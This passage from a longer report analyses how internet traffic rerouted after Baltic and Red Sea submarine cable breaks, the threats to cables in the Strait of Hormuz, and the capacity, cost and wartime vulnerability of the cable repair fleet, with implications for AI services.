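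A delay of 5 or even 20 milliseconds makes little difference to someone loading a web page or waiting for a chatbot to write a paragraph, though packet loss would have mattered more.

Aben found higher packet loss in the last two hours of the C-Lion1 measurements, about ten hours after the break. He could not explain it, but thought it was unlikely to be an immediate effect of the break because it came so much later. The cable failed at about four on a Monday morning in Finland, so links with spare capacity at night could conceivably have filled up during the working day and caused the loss, but nothing in the measurements confirms this.

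Packet loss also rose temporarily on 28 November, around the time the repair ship left the site. Aben and Vaquero Ortiz (2025), in *How the Internet routed around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea*, call the cause unclear. Some operators may have moved traffic back to the repaired cable less smoothly than they moved it away after the damage.

The Latvia–Sweden cable break in January 2025 looked much like the earlier ones. Latency between selected RIPE Atlas anchors rose by 5 to 20 milliseconds at around 00:45 UTC, with no corresponding packet loss (Viviers, 2025, *Analysing the Baltic Sea Cable Breaks with RIPE Atlas*).

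RIPE Atlas can detect packet loss after a cable break if the loss is large enough. Aben and Vaquero Ortiz applied the same kind of measurement to the rock slide that disabled four West African cables in March 2024. Latency rose by 20 to 30 milliseconds, and packet loss rose at the same moment. This makes the Baltic result more convincing, because a severe bandwidth shortage between the Baltic anchors would probably have shown up too.

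The Lithuanian result is the weaker of the two. It relies on only five anchors in Lithuania, each accounting for a fifth of the pairs, so one network's choice of backup route could change the 20 percent figure substantially. The Finnish and German result relies on many more pairs, but still on only 12 anchors in Finland. Aben says he does not know whether either result can be extended to a whole country.

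### Where the traffic went

Pings measure a path's delay but not its route, so RIPE NCC's researchers then used traceroute, which lists the routers a packet passes through. Viviers reports the results for 2,141 paths between German and Finnish anchors. There are only 1,200 possible pairs, so the count must treat each direction as a separate path.

| What changed after the C-Lion1 break | Paths | Share |
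|---|---|---|
| Packets passed through different networks | 637 | 29.8% |
| Same networks, but different routers inside them | 1,044 | 48.8% |
| No visible change | 460 | 21.5% |

The largest group of paths changed within a single network, which suggests that many operators had spare routes of their own. Some of these changes may have been unrelated to the cable damage, since routers also switch paths on ordinary days.

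The 460 paths with no visible change may still have been affected by the damage. An operator can move the connection between two routers from one cable to another without changing either router's address, which Viviers calls circuit-level rerouting. Traceroute then returns the same list of addresses as before. A path that never used C-Lion1 would look the same, so the 21.5 percent does not measure how much traffic avoided the broken cable.

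Traceroute showed a change on almost four-fifths of the paths, but latency rose on only about 30 percent, so many of the alternative routes must have been about as long as the originals. The share of paths that slowed by more than 3 milliseconds ranged from 5.2 to 38 percent across the three groups of paths.

### What one cloud company saw

Cloudflare delivers websites and runs cloud services for other companies, so it can see changes in how much data users request. Belson's *Resilient Internet connectivity in Europe mitigates impact from multiple cable cuts* found no apparent change in the volume of Cloudflare's traffic in Lithuania, Sweden, Finland or Germany around the two November breaks. The blocks of internet addresses that networks announced as reachable also stayed the same, which suggests that no sizable network had gone offline.

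Connections in Finland seemed to improve on the night C-Lion1 failed. Median measured bandwidth rose from about 50 megabits per second to just over 200, and median latency fell from around 30 milliseconds to 13. Belson doubts that rerouting caused this, because the change began before the cable broke and faded a few hours later.

Steady traffic is weaker evidence about AI services than about the web as a whole. Companies like Cloudflare store copies of popular pages and videos close to users, who can then load them without using a cable to another country. An AI model usually has to compute each answer afresh, so if the model runs abroad, both the request and the answer have to cross the border. Cloudflare's total traffic could hold steady even if a few AI services hosted abroad had slowed down.

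RIPE Atlas anchors also provide little information about the traffic that AI companies send between their own sites, because the anchors measure paths across the public internet and much of this traffic runs on private networks. If one of those companies had leased fiber in C-Lion1 to connect two data centers, its engineers would have known how well their backup worked, but an outsider could not have found out from RIPE Atlas.

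Very short interruptions are also hard to detect. Each pair exchanges pings only every four minutes, so a ten-second interruption would coincide with a ping on only about 4 percent of the affected paths.

### How much room was left for another break

Aben argues that the backup routes had enough capacity for each of the November breaks. Latency on the affected paths rose in a single step, as it would if packets had moved to a longer route. If the backup routes had been too small, packet loss should have increased, or latency should have climbed gradually as queues grew.

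The Lithuanian break was a fairly demanding test of the remaining links. The chief technology officer of Telia Lietuva, which operates BCS, said the cable had carried about a third of the country's internet capacity. If that means a third of the total capacity of Lithuania's external links, and if operators added none after the break, the traffic that remained fit into the other two-thirds. The packet-loss measurements ran until 10 p.m. local time on Sunday, so they covered more than the quiet morning hours when the cable failed.

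But these measurements cannot show how close the remaining links were to full. The hypothetical region with five links, which carries 60 terabits per second of traffic on 100 terabits of capacity, would be 92 percent full after losing its largest link. A region with the same traffic but 150 terabits of capacity would be only 52 percent full after the same loss. Neither would have to drop packets, and ping times might be almost the same in both. If each then lost a 25-terabit link, the first could carry only two-thirds of its traffic, while the second would still have 90 terabits of capacity for its 60 terabits of traffic.

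Aben describes researchers as blind to what would happen if another link, or many, broke. To predict this, an outsider would need to know how much traffic each link carries and which backup contracts apply, and Aben knows of no comprehensive public source for this information.

James Cowie, Emile Aben and Alun Davies were more confident in a later analysis of three Baltic breaks, where they saw "an ample reservoir of decentralised connectivity" in this part of Europe (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *A Deep Dive Into the Baltic Sea Cable Cuts*, 2024). The evidence supports this for the number and variety of routes, but much less clearly for bandwidth, because packet loss would have stayed low whether the remaining links were half full or nearly full.

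The damage on 25 December 2024 disrupted three data cables between Finland and Estonia at once, which made it a partial test of a larger loss. According to the Estonian Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' *Communication cables between Estonia and Finland disrupted, but communication services are working*, end users noticed no real effect, and Estonia has several alternative connections by sea and land. The ministry relied on information from telecom companies, which had an interest in sounding reassuring, but a serious outage over Christmas would have been hard to hide.

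The three Baltic states may still have less protection than the Nordic countries and Germany. Alex Semenyaka of RIPE NCC told the Riga meeting that they have few cross-border connections, some of them submarine cables, so traffic with neighboring countries is especially vulnerable. Local networks also make too little use of nearby internet exchanges, so some traffic that could stay in the region takes long detours, in extreme cases through India or Venezuela. Lithuania has the most varied external connections of the three, so Estonia and Latvia might not recover as smoothly from losing a third of their capacity as Lithuania did in November 2024.

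## The Red Sea and the Gulf: many cables through one passage

A chokepoint is a place where routes that look separate run close together, so one accident can break several of them. A company in Mumbai with capacity on three cables to Europe can lose all three to a single anchor if they all pass through the Red Sea.

About 90 percent of communications between Europe and Asia pass through the Red Sea, according to TeleGeography's *What We Know (And Don't) About Multiple Cable Faults*. The Bab el-Mandeb strait, at the sea's southern end, is 14 miles wide. The International Cable Protection Committee counted 15 submarine cables in the strait in 2025, according to Newsday.

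### Why the cables run together

The Red Sea is the most direct water route between the Indian Ocean and the Mediterranean, so cables follow the same path as ships. The cables are at risk because the sea is fairly shallow and ships drop anchor while they wait to enter the Suez Canal. Permit rules and the shape of the seabed sometimes push cables even closer together.

Companies keep using the Red Sea route because it is cheaper. In a podcast by the network-monitoring company Kentik (2025), its analyst Doug Madory explained that heavy use has lowered the route's price, which attracts still more users. A land route that avoids the Red Sea costs more. Madory suggested ten times as much, as an illustration rather than a quoted price. For most companies, an occasional outage costs less than paying that premium every year.

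Estimates of the Red Sea's share of world traffic differ widely. CSIS's *Red Sea Cable Damage Reveals Soft Underbelly of Global Economy* gives an often repeated figure of 17 percent of global internet traffic. In The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), TeleGeography's Alan Mauldin put the share at about 3 percent of global demand for international capacity and about 10 percent of traffic between regions. Mauldin's figures are probably more reliable, because his company tracks international bandwidth and he specified what each percentage refers to. They are also compatible with the 90 percent figure for traffic between Europe and Asia, because that traffic is a small part of the world total.

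If the Red Sea cables fail, data can go south around Africa, or east across the Pacific, the United States and the Atlantic. Both detours are thousands of kilometers longer.

### February 2024: a drifting ship

In November 2023 the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of western Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea. In February 2024 their missiles struck the Rubymar, a cargo ship carrying fertilizer. The crew dropped anchor and abandoned ship. The Rubymar drifted for about two weeks, dragging its anchor, and sank on 2 March.

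Three cables failed on 24 February: AAE-1, EIG and Seacom. Some reports counted four because part of the industry knows Seacom by a second name, TGN-Eurasia. EIG had already been out of service since December, so the day's real loss was two working cables, according to Madory, in *What Caused the Red Sea Submarine Cable Cuts?*

Madory worked out the timing from public routing records. At 09:46 UTC, networks in East Africa began to lose service from Tata, an Indian carrier that owns part of Seacom. About five minutes later, a second group of networks lost connections. They were mostly along AAE-1's route toward Asia, some as far away as Vietnam. The Tanzanian provider Simbanet had bought service from both Tata and another carrier, Cogent, but both connections ran through the Red Sea. It lost Tata in the first break and Cogent in the second.

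The five-minute gap also helps explain why Sahoo and Acharya found no pair of networks that withdrew routes in the same minute that day. Their one-minute window can miss a case where one anchor breaks two cables a few minutes apart.

The Houthi-run telecommunications ministry denied involvement in the damage. The general manager of the International Cable Protection Committee said it was "generally accepted" that the Rubymar's anchor had caused it, according to Transport Topics' *Anchor From Houthi-Sunk Ship May Have Severed Red Sea Cables*. If so, the cable damage was probably a side effect of the deliberate attack on the ship.

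Companies disagreed about how much traffic the breaks affected. HGC, a Hong Kong carrier, estimated 25 percent, while RETN, another network company, later estimated that close to 70 percent of the data flow between Europe and Asia was disrupted. Wooden (2024), in *Red Sea cable cuts’ impact was ‘severely underestimated’*, reports both figures. HGC described four broken cables out of more than 15, which is about a quarter, so its estimate may be little more than the share of cables that broke. If so, HGC counted Seacom twice and included EIG, which was carrying no traffic.

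RETN based its figure on its own network diagnostics and reports from internet providers in Southeast Asia. The figure may include traffic that still got through but slowed down because rerouted data had crowded onto the surviving cables. Neither number is a good estimate of lost bandwidth, and TeleGeography noted at the time that 11 of the Red Sea's 14 cables were still working.

Repairs took about six months, mainly because two rival authorities in Yemen each wanted to control access to the damaged cables. The internationally recognized government approved work on Seacom and EIG but refused a permit for AAE-1, whose owners include the telecom company TeleYemen (Insurance Journal, 2024). The Houthis required their own permits while they were still firing at ships. AAE-1 was still the first to return to service, in mid-July, after months of negotiation (Solon and Hatem, 2024). The ship that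 repaired it then stayed to repair the other two.

AAE-1 broke again in the Red Sea in December 2024 and stayed out of service for about four months, according to Gulf News (2025). The PEACE cable broke in March 2025 and was working again after three weeks. A Red Sea repair can therefore be fairly routine if a ship can reach the fault.

### September 2025, hour by hour

The SMW4, IMEWE, FALCON and EIG cables failed in September 2025. EIG had also been one of the three that failed in 2024. The first reports placed the damage near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, but Cloudflare's *Online outages* (2025) later corrected the location to Yemeni waters. The long repair delay also fits Yemen better.

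The first effects appeared late on 5 September, UTC. Bhatia (2025), in *Submarine cable cuts at Jeddah impact connectivity in the Indian subcontinent*, reports that latency between India and Europe jumped at 22:30 (4 a.m. in India). At about 22:45, RIPE Atlas anchors in France and India recorded a latency increase of roughly 100 milliseconds and a rise in packet loss, according to slides on the work of Aben and Vaquero Ortiz. By about 23:00, Cloudflare's test traffic was taking 20 percent longer between New Delhi and London and 30 percent longer between Mumbai and Frankfurt.

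A detour of about 10,000 km adds 100 milliseconds to the round trip. Bhatia traced one such detour from a server in Europe to Airtel, a large Indian telecom company. The packets crossed the Atlantic to Washington, continued overland to Los Angeles, and then crossed the Pacific to India. The round trip took 335 milliseconds.

Microsoft said its problems began at 05:45 UTC on 6 September, seven hours after latency first jumped. It did not explain the gap. One of the four cables may have broken later, or the alternative routes may have filled up as the working day began in India and the Gulf.

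The effect on ordinary users was greatest later that day. Cloudflare measured it in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates:

| Network or area | Hours on 6 September (UTC) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sindh and Punjab, Pakistan | 12:00 to 20:00 | Traffic fell by 25 to 30 percent |
| Etisalat, UAE | 11:00 to 22:00 | Traffic fell by up to 28 percent |
| du, UAE | 11:00 to 22:00 | Median bandwidth fell from 25 to as little as 9.8 megabits per second, and median latency doubled to over 60 milliseconds |

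These hours run from mid-afternoon or early evening until after midnight local time, when many people are at home and online. In Pakistan the drop began more than 13 hours after the first break, probably because the remaining links had enough capacity for the night and morning but too little for the evening. Pakistan's main telecom company had warned customers to expect slower service at peak hours.

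Hicks, in *Diving Into the Red Sea Cable Cuts & More Outage News*, found that after the cuts, traffic between Amazon's cloud and European destinations took 100 to 200 milliseconds longer but lost almost no packets. Connections from Riyadh to other countries did lose packets, as did regional routes through Jeddah. Hicks attributed the losses to damage at Jeddah. If the breaks were in Yemeni waters, it is more likely that these routes depended on cables that come ashore at Jeddah and continue south.

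In India, the effect depended on what people were doing online. Bhatia estimates that more than 90 percent of traffic on Indian consumer networks stays within the country, because popular services keep copies of their content there. Someone watching a video might have noticed nothing, while a firm that handled phone calls for European customers could have had all its traffic on the slower routes.

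### Causes and repairs

The International Cable Protection Committee's early analysis suggested that a commercial ship dragging its anchor caused the damage. A minister in Yemen's recognized government linked the damage to Houthi attacks, but *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (Gambrell, 2025) cites no evidence from him that the Houthis had targeted the cables. Madory knew of a suspected ship but declined to name it because he could not confirm the report.

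Service recovered long before the cables were repaired. Bhatia saw latency to Airtel's network falling by 15 September, which suggests that the company had found capacity elsewhere. The industry blog *Subsea Cable Updates For Africa In 2026* (2026) reported that all four cables were still broken in January 2026, and that talks between the Houthis and Oman on a promise not to fire at repair ships had collapsed. According to Mauldin's *Navigating Hostile Waters* (2026), three of the four repairs took five months, and the last cable was still out of service in March.

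The physical damage in the Red Sea was much like that in the Baltic, but latency rose at least five times as much, and packet loss rose too. Networks around the Baltic could switch to many other routes of similar length, while most alternatives to the damaged Red Sea cables were in the same passage or on the far side of a continent. The comparison isn't quite even, since four cables failed in the Red Sea and no more than three data cables were down at once in the Baltic. Repairs took months off Yemen, compared with ten to twelve days after the Baltic breaks of late 2024.

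### Azure and the smaller networks

Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, rents computing power and software, including AI models, to other companies. On 6 September, Microsoft warned that traffic through the Middle East might be slower and said that other traffic was unaffected. It rerouted data and reported no interruption of service, according to Techzine (2025). It declared the problem resolved on 7 September, according to The Maritime Executive's *Subsea Cable Cuts in Red Sea Increase Data Delays* (2025). The cables stayed broken for months, so "resolved" meant that Azure was working over other routes, some probably longer.

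Kentik measured higher latency during the incident at every cloud company it tracked. It runs small test programs in the companies' data centers around the world and has them ping one another. Even connections between two data centers of the same company, usually the most stable kind, slowed down. Many headlines presented the incident as a Microsoft problem because Microsoft was the only one of these companies to publish a warning.

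Large cloud companies can absorb this kind of damage because they have capacity on many cables and can decide which traffic goes where. Cloudflare's tests over the public internet slowed by 20 to 30 percent between some pairs of cities, but latency on its private network between the same cities did not change. The newest and largest Red Sea cables also survived, so a company with capacity on those could keep some of its traffic on the short route.

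Owning a private network does not guarantee enough spare capacity. Microsoft said in an advisory quoted by Converge Digest (2025) that it was still discussing "alternate capacity options and providers in the region". Two days before the Red Sea damage, fiber faults in Bulgaria had left Google's site in Sofia with too little bandwidth. Hicks reports that Gmail, YouTube and other Google services had problems in southeastern Europe for about an hour, until engineers moved the traffic by hand.

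Smaller providers usually buy their international connections from a handful of large carriers. When a cable breaks, several providers can lose the same carrier at once and then compete for the remaining capacity. The Emirati company du lost some of its carriers on 6 September and within a few hours had a new connection through Gulf Bridge International, which has a land route through Iraq to Turkey. Madory assumes this took urgent phone calls and probably money. A provider with less money or fewer contacts might have waited days.

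The Azure episode is evidence that losing four cables in a major chokepoint can slow a large cloud company's services without cutting off its data centers. Less is known about how much data those data centers could still exchange, because neither Microsoft nor the outside monitors published the remaining bandwidth.

### Threats in the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is a second and much smaller chokepoint for data. Cable companies had long had difficulties with Iran, so they laid all their cables close together on the Omani side. The United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and the fighting raised the possibility that Iran would attack the cables or that a damaged ship would break them by accident.

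Iran's warnings became more specific over the year. In April it described the cables as a weak point for the region's digital economy, according to The Express Tribune's *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (2026). On 9 May a military spokesman said that Iran would charge fees for them (The National, 2026). In October a senior officer of the Revolutionary Guards said that Iran could target seven cables in the strait if its infrastructure were attacked. EconoTimes' *Iran Guard Cites Hormuz Cables* (2026) compares that number with an industry count of five active cable segments.

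Two Iranian security officials then told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack Gulf cables if the war resumed and would try to prevent repairs. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, interprets the threats as a way to make Gulf governments and American companies fear for their investments and press the US government to hold back. If he is right, the threats could help Iran even if it never attacked a cable.

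A later Jerusalem Post article, *Iran suspected of sending ships to map, operate against undersea internet cables*, describes suspicions that Iran-linked ships had surveyed cables and placed mines around them. No Iranian attack on a Hormuz cable had been publicly confirmed by then. But Iran had attacked data centers directly in March, when its strikes hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE and damaged infrastructure near a third in Bahrain.

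The maritime data company Windward said in May that Alcatel Submarine Networks, a major cable installer, had paused all its repair work in the region because of Iran's statement about fees. Alcatel had not confirmed this to The National. Windward also called the Gulf the main remaining data link between Europe and Asia, which is wrong according to TeleGeography's figures. Less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through Hormuz, and the cables between Europe and Asia run through the Red Sea, at least 900 miles away.

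The damage would therefore fall mainly on the Gulf states, and even they have other connections. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar have land links to Saudi Arabia. Most of the UAE's submarine cables come ashore outside the strait, and most of Saudi Arabia's international bandwidth arrives on its Red Sea coast. Mauldin doubts that the land links could carry all the traffic if the Gulf cables failed. Relying on the land links might also replace one chokepoint with the other, because data sent west across Saudi Arabia may still leave by the Red Sea.

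### New routes over land

Danger in the Red Sea and the Gulf has delayed cables meant to add capacity. Five new systems through the Red Sea, including the very large 2Africa, were on hold in March 2026. The owners of one of them, SeaMeWe-6, had planned to avoid the Red Sea by landing in Bahrain and crossing Saudi Arabia overland, but the war in the Gulf appears to have delayed that route too. War risk also stopped work on 2Africa's Gulf section, according to the law firm Steptoe.

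Gulf states and American technology companies are now paying for more connections by land. Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million on land and submarine connections across the Middle East by 2030. For Gulf governments that hope to become AI hubs, a route north through Iraq and Turkey is valuable for more than its bandwidth because it avoids both Hormuz and the Red Sea.

Land routes also cross borders and conflict zones. Saboteurs cut the Aletar fiber in Syria in 2026 and significantly disrupted the country's internet, according to Kentik. It describes the attack as part of a series against Syrian infrastructure since the change of government in 2024.

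## Repair ships and the time it takes to restore a cable

An ordinary repair to a submarine cable takes two to eight weeks. The Baltic repairs of late 2024 took less time, and those off Yemen took far longer.

### From the alarm to the last splice

After the alarm, engineers find the damage by sending a pulse of light down the fiber and timing the echo. If the echo returns after 4 milliseconds, the light has made an 800 km round trip, so the break is 400 km away. If the fibers are intact but seawater has reached the power conductor, engineers instead measure the voltage to calculate where current is leaking into the sea. They usually locate the damage within hours.

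About half of all faults are electrical faults of this kind, called shunt faults, according to *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025). The light path stays intact, so the cable can often keep carrying traffic until a ship is free.

The operator then calls the company that maintains the cable. Its repair ships wait in port and can typically leave within 24 hours, after loading spare cable and any repeaters they need from a depot on shore. The voyage takes seven to eight days on average and can take two weeks.

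The ship may also need a permit. Many countries require one for work in their territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast, and some also require one in their exclusive economic zone, which extends to 200. Nearly all faults happen within that distance, so almost any repair could need some government's permission. India requires companies to post a bond, and Indonesia's rules favor local ships. In 2019, Southeast Asian governments agreed on nonbinding guidelines for faster permits.

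At the site, the crew finds the cable with a grapnel (a hook on a long line) or a remotely operated vehicle and brings up the two ends one at a time. They test each end to check that the rest of the cable works. The ends can't meet at the surface because the cable has little slack, so the crew splices in spare cable. In deep water, the added piece may be several kilometers long.

A splice has to carry light and electricity and withstand the pressure of the deep sea. Technicians fuse each pair of glass fibers end to end, reconnect the power conductor and mold new insulation around the joint. One joint can take about a day, and most repairs need two joints. Staff at the landing stations then test the whole cable, the crew lowers it to the seabed, and operators move their traffic back.

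The times for sailing and for getting a ship ready in the table come from Constable and colleagues. The others are rough working figures.

| Stage | Usual time | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the fault | Hours | Several breaks in one cable |
| Assigning and loading a ship | 1 day | The ship is busy elsewhere |
| Getting a permit | None to a month | Slow agencies, disputed waters |
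| Sailing to the site | 7 to 8 days, at most about 14 | A distant home port |
| Recovering and splicing the cable | 3 to 10 days | Storms, deep water, buried cable |
| Final tests | Hours to a day | A second fault that the first one hid |

The stages of a repair take about two weeks in total if a ship is available and there is no wait for a permit. A month's wait for a permit, a long voyage and some bad weather can extend the total to eight weeks.

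### How many ships there are, and who pays for them

Nikolich and Gallo count about 22 ships equipped to repair submarine cables. Testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) describes a repair fleet of 62 ships and quotes a British parliamentary report that called repair procedures "efficient, well tested and robust". The larger number is misleading because it matches Constable and colleagues' count of all ships that install or maintain submarine data cables, which excludes Russian vessels and shallow-water barges. Of those ships, 26 install cables, 19 have contracts for maintenance only, and 16 switch between the two.

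So 22 is a reasonable estimate of the number of ships on call at any time. Ships that lay cables could also help in an emergency, since repairs require much of the same equipment. But a ship in the middle of an installation might need weeks to reach a stopping point, and its customer would have to agree to the delay.

Many cable ships are old. About 60 percent of the fleet was purpose-built for cable work, and about four-fifths of those ships entered service more than 20 years ago. Cable ships last longer than cargo ships because they spend much of their time waiting in port, and owners expect them to last about 40 years. Six ships that do maintenance work have already passed that age, and another six will reach it within a decade.

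Cable owners pay for the ships through regional maintenance agreements. Each owner pays a fixed yearly fee for access to the ships in its region, plus the running costs when it calls one out. In a consortium agreement, the owners split the fixed costs according to how many kilometers of cable each has there. The first such agreement, in 1965, covered the Atlantic. Around 2015, two large cable installers began offering private agreements, in which each owner negotiates its own price and the ship operator bears more of the financial risk.

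An older repair ship costs $14 million to $16 million a year even if it never leaves port. Half of the cable owners in Constable and colleagues' survey said they would pay more for shorter queues or faster repairs, but 30 percent would not. *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* describes repair as less profitable than building new cables, and the rush to build leaves the industry with few resources for repair. Owners thus have good reason to pay for enough ships to handle an average year, but little reason to fund extra ones that would be useful only after a large attack.

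### Why scattered faults are manageable

On average, the fleet has spare capacity. If 22 ships handle 200 repairs a year and each repair takes two weeks, the ships are busy about 35 percent of the time. Constable and colleagues treat 60 percent as the highest level that keeps the risk of queues low.

But slightly more than half of all repairs are in Southeast Asia, where ships are often busy 80 to 90 percent of the time and damaged cables already have to wait for repair. CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership* counts 27 breaks between 2018 and 2022 in the cables linking the Matsu islands to Taiwan, more than five a year. In the Atlantic, two overlapping agreements have six ships between them, probably one more than they need. Nikolich and Gallo's view that the fleet easily handles ordinary faults is therefore right for the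 Atlantic but too optimistic for Southeast Asia.

Some places have no repair ship nearby. Existing agreements do not cover planned cables in the Arctic, and repairs there would require ships built for polar ice. The planned Polar Connect cable may therefore be harder to repair than the Red Sea cables it is meant to back up.

### Ten faults and two ships

Suppose a region has two repair ships and ten cable faults a year, and each repair takes two weeks. If the faults are spread evenly over the year, a ship is always free. Each cable is out for two weeks, so the region loses 20 cable-weeks of service a year.

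Now suppose that all ten cables break on the same day. The ships restore two cables every two weeks, so the last pair returns after ten weeks. The average cable is out for six weeks, for a total of 60 cable-weeks of lost service. That is three times as much as before, with the same number of faults, ships and hours of work.

| Repair ships | Last cable restored | Total lost service |
|---|---|---|
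| 2 | 10 weeks | 60 cable-weeks |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 44 cable-weeks |
| 5 | 4 weeks | 30 cable-weeks |
| 10 | 2 weeks | 20 cable-weeks |

The order of repairs can matter more than the number of ships. Suppose five of the ten broken cables are the only links of the five-link region described earlier, whose two largest links together have just enough capacity for all its traffic. If the ships repair those two first, all the traffic can flow again after two weeks. If they repair the region's cables last, the region is isolated for six weeks and may not have enough capacity until week ten.

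When several cables break at once, the order of repairs depends on the maintenance agreement. Some agreements set formal rules, but some cable owners prefer to settle priorities among themselves. This can work when the owners deal with one another every year and expect to need a favor in return, but it is less likely to work if each owner's government is pressing for its own cable to be repaired first. An AI company has no automatic claim to an early repair, and a government that sets the order might reasonably put a country with no other connection ahead of a company that has five others.

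The queue can also keep growing. Two ships that each need two weeks per repair can restore two cables every two weeks. If an attacker breaks three in that time, the backlog grows by one cable every two weeks for as long as the attacks continue. Nikolich and Gallo conclude that an adversary could disrupt global communications by causing damage in several places faster than ships can repair it. The European Commission's 2025 plan for cable security, which Constable and colleagues quote, similarly found that existing ships repair individual cables reasonably quickly but are too few to respond in time to simultaneous attacks in different European seas.

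### Repairs in wartime

A cable ship is easy to attack because it has to stay in nearly the same place while the crew works on a splice, sometimes for days, with the cable hanging from it. An owner may refuse to send it into a conflict zone if insurers will not cover the voyage or charge too much. A government can offer to pay for a lost ship, but the ship cannot be replaced quickly. If one of the 22 repair ships sinks, the world loses almost 5 percent of its repair capacity until a new ship is ready.

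Naval escorts could persuade some owners to send their repair ships. They would work best for a few urgent repairs, because each repair could occupy a warship for a week or more, and faults in several seas would require several warships. Escorts also protect less well against mines or long-range missiles than against small boats.

A country at war can hold up repairs in its own waters by refusing permits or threatening repair ships, as the long delays off Yemen showed on a small scale. But it cannot use permits to stop repairs near its opponent's coast. US authorities, for example, could quickly approve a repair off California if they had a ship to send. Control over permits therefore matters most for cables that pass through a third country's waters or a contested strait.

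Another problem in the Pacific is that one of the main repair companies is under Chinese control. Three operators handle repairs in much of the region under an agreement called the Yokohama Zone. One of them is S.B. Submarine Systems, a Shanghai company that has repaired cables owned by Google and Meta. Its majority owner belongs to the state-owned China Telecommunications Corporation.

US officials have worried that Chinese repair crews could use their access for espionage. Nikolich and Gallo raise a different concern, that the Chinese government could keep the company's ships in port during a conflict over Taiwan. American and allied cables would then wait longer for repairs, even without any sabotage. The other two operators could still work, and operators under private agreements might help. Outsiders can't easily estimate how much slower repairs would be, because the Yokohama Zone did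 not supply data for Constable and colleagues' study.

Wartime repairs also depend on trained crews and on spare cable that fits the damaged system, neither of which is easy to find at short notice. Repair ships are also vulnerable to cyberattack. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, introduced cybersecurity rules for new vessels in 2025, but they do not apply to older ships, which make up most of the repair fleet.

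### The US Cable Security Fleet

The US government no longer operates its own repair ship. The Navy deactivated its cable ship, the Zeus, in 2025 after four decades of service. That leaves the Cable Security Fleet, which Congress authorized in the fiscal 2020 defense act. A Hoover Institution paper by Sherman describes the fleet as two privately owned ships on standby to repair cables that matter to US national security, including cables that do not land in the United States.

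The program pays $5 million a year for each ship, about a third of an older ship's yearly fixed costs. The owner has to earn the rest from ordinary customers.

Funding for the program has been uncertain. For fiscal 2026, the House Appropriations Committee approved $10 million and its Senate counterpart approved nothing, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. Congress provided the $10 million but canceled $12.4 million in unspent money from earlier years. In its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2027*, the Maritime Administration requests nothing for the program but asks Congress to double the money for a similar one that keeps fuel tankers available to the military.

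Some members of Congress want to expand the fleet instead. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cable Security Fleet Expansion Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Miller of Ohio introduced in May, would require at least six ships and raise the annual payment to as much as $7 million per ship, or $42 million for six. A congressional press release on Capitol Releases lists $30 million for expanding the fleet, enough for six ships at the current rate.

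These payments can secure ships quickly, but they do not necessarily enlarge the world's repair fleet. If the government signs up a ship that already repairs cables, American cables are repaired sooner while others wait longer. Nikolich and Gallo want a larger fleet and a federal authority with emergency powers to decide which cables are repaired first. In the hypothetical case with ten faults, such an authority could have the most important links restored after two weeks, but two ships would still need ten weeks to finish all the repairs.

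### What new ships would cost

*Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era*, an article in the University of Miami Law Review, proposes a "sea shot" that includes ten new repair ships for the United States and its allies. Constable and colleagues estimate that a dedicated repair ship from an Asian shipyard costs $105 million to $120 million, so ten would cost $1.05 billion to $1.2 billion. European yards charge 10 to 20 percent more.

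That would be a large addition to a fleet of about 22, but each new ship can take up to five years to build. Converting a used ship takes about a year once the buyer has found one. Owners have preferred conversion because it was cheaper, but demand from the offshore oil and gas industry has helped quadruple the price of suitable hulls in five years. A conversion now costs $95 million to $130 million in total, so it saves time but little or no money.

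Most of the investment that Constable and colleagues forecast would only maintain the present level of service. They expect cable owners to need 20 new repair ships by 2040, of which 15 would replace ships that wear out and up to five would be added for Asia. The new ships would cost about $3 billion in total if they could all install cables too. If they could only do repairs, they would cost $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion, but their owners could not earn as much from other work between faults.

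The forecast also assumes that faults will follow past patterns. It projects that cable length will grow 48 percent by 2040 but yearly repairs only 36 percent, because faults per kilometer should continue to fall. It does not account for a campaign of deliberate damage, so 20 new ships would add little to the world's emergency capacity.

Shipyards are busy, and many of the new cable ships are for laying power cables. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Maritime Market* (2026) describes a new ship, mainly for offshore wind farms and links between power grids, that can carry 28,000 tons of cable, about four times as much as a typical new ship for laying data cables. The same article reports that OMS Group, a builder of data cables, has ordered two cable-laying ships in Norway. Such orders may ease the shortage if the new ships take over installation work and older ones move to repairs.

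Other governments are considering ships of their own. The European Union has discussed a reserve fleet for emergency repairs, Japan plans subsidies, and India's telecom regulator has recommended studying how to finance an Indian-flagged repair ship. National ships would be more dependable in a crisis than foreign ones. But if each served only its own country, some could sit idle while cables elsewhere needed repair, a waste the regional agreements were meant to avoid.

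### Fiber on land

Crews usually repair long-haul fiber on land in hours or days because they can drive to the break with replacement cable. They often need no foreign permit. A country also has many more repair crews than cable ships, so different crews can work on breaks in different cities at the same time.

Splicing a cable on land can take more work than splicing one at sea, because land cables can have hundreds of fibers, while submarine cables usually have a few dozen at most. If a digger breaks a cable with 864 fibers, arranged in flat ribbons of 12 that technicians can fuse together in one go, each end of the replacement piece needs 72 splices. At five minutes per splice, that takes six hours with a team at each end working at the same time, plus the time to reach the site and dig. Technicians can start with the ribbons that carry the most important traffic, so some service may return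 after the first hour of splicing.

Floods, landslides or fighting can keep repair crews away for much longer than usual, and a break in a remote tunnel or under a river may take days to reach. In ordinary conditions, an attacker trying to keep a data center offline by breaking its land fiber would have to do new damage every day or two, with police and repair crews already looking for the cause.

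## What a training run needs from outside its site

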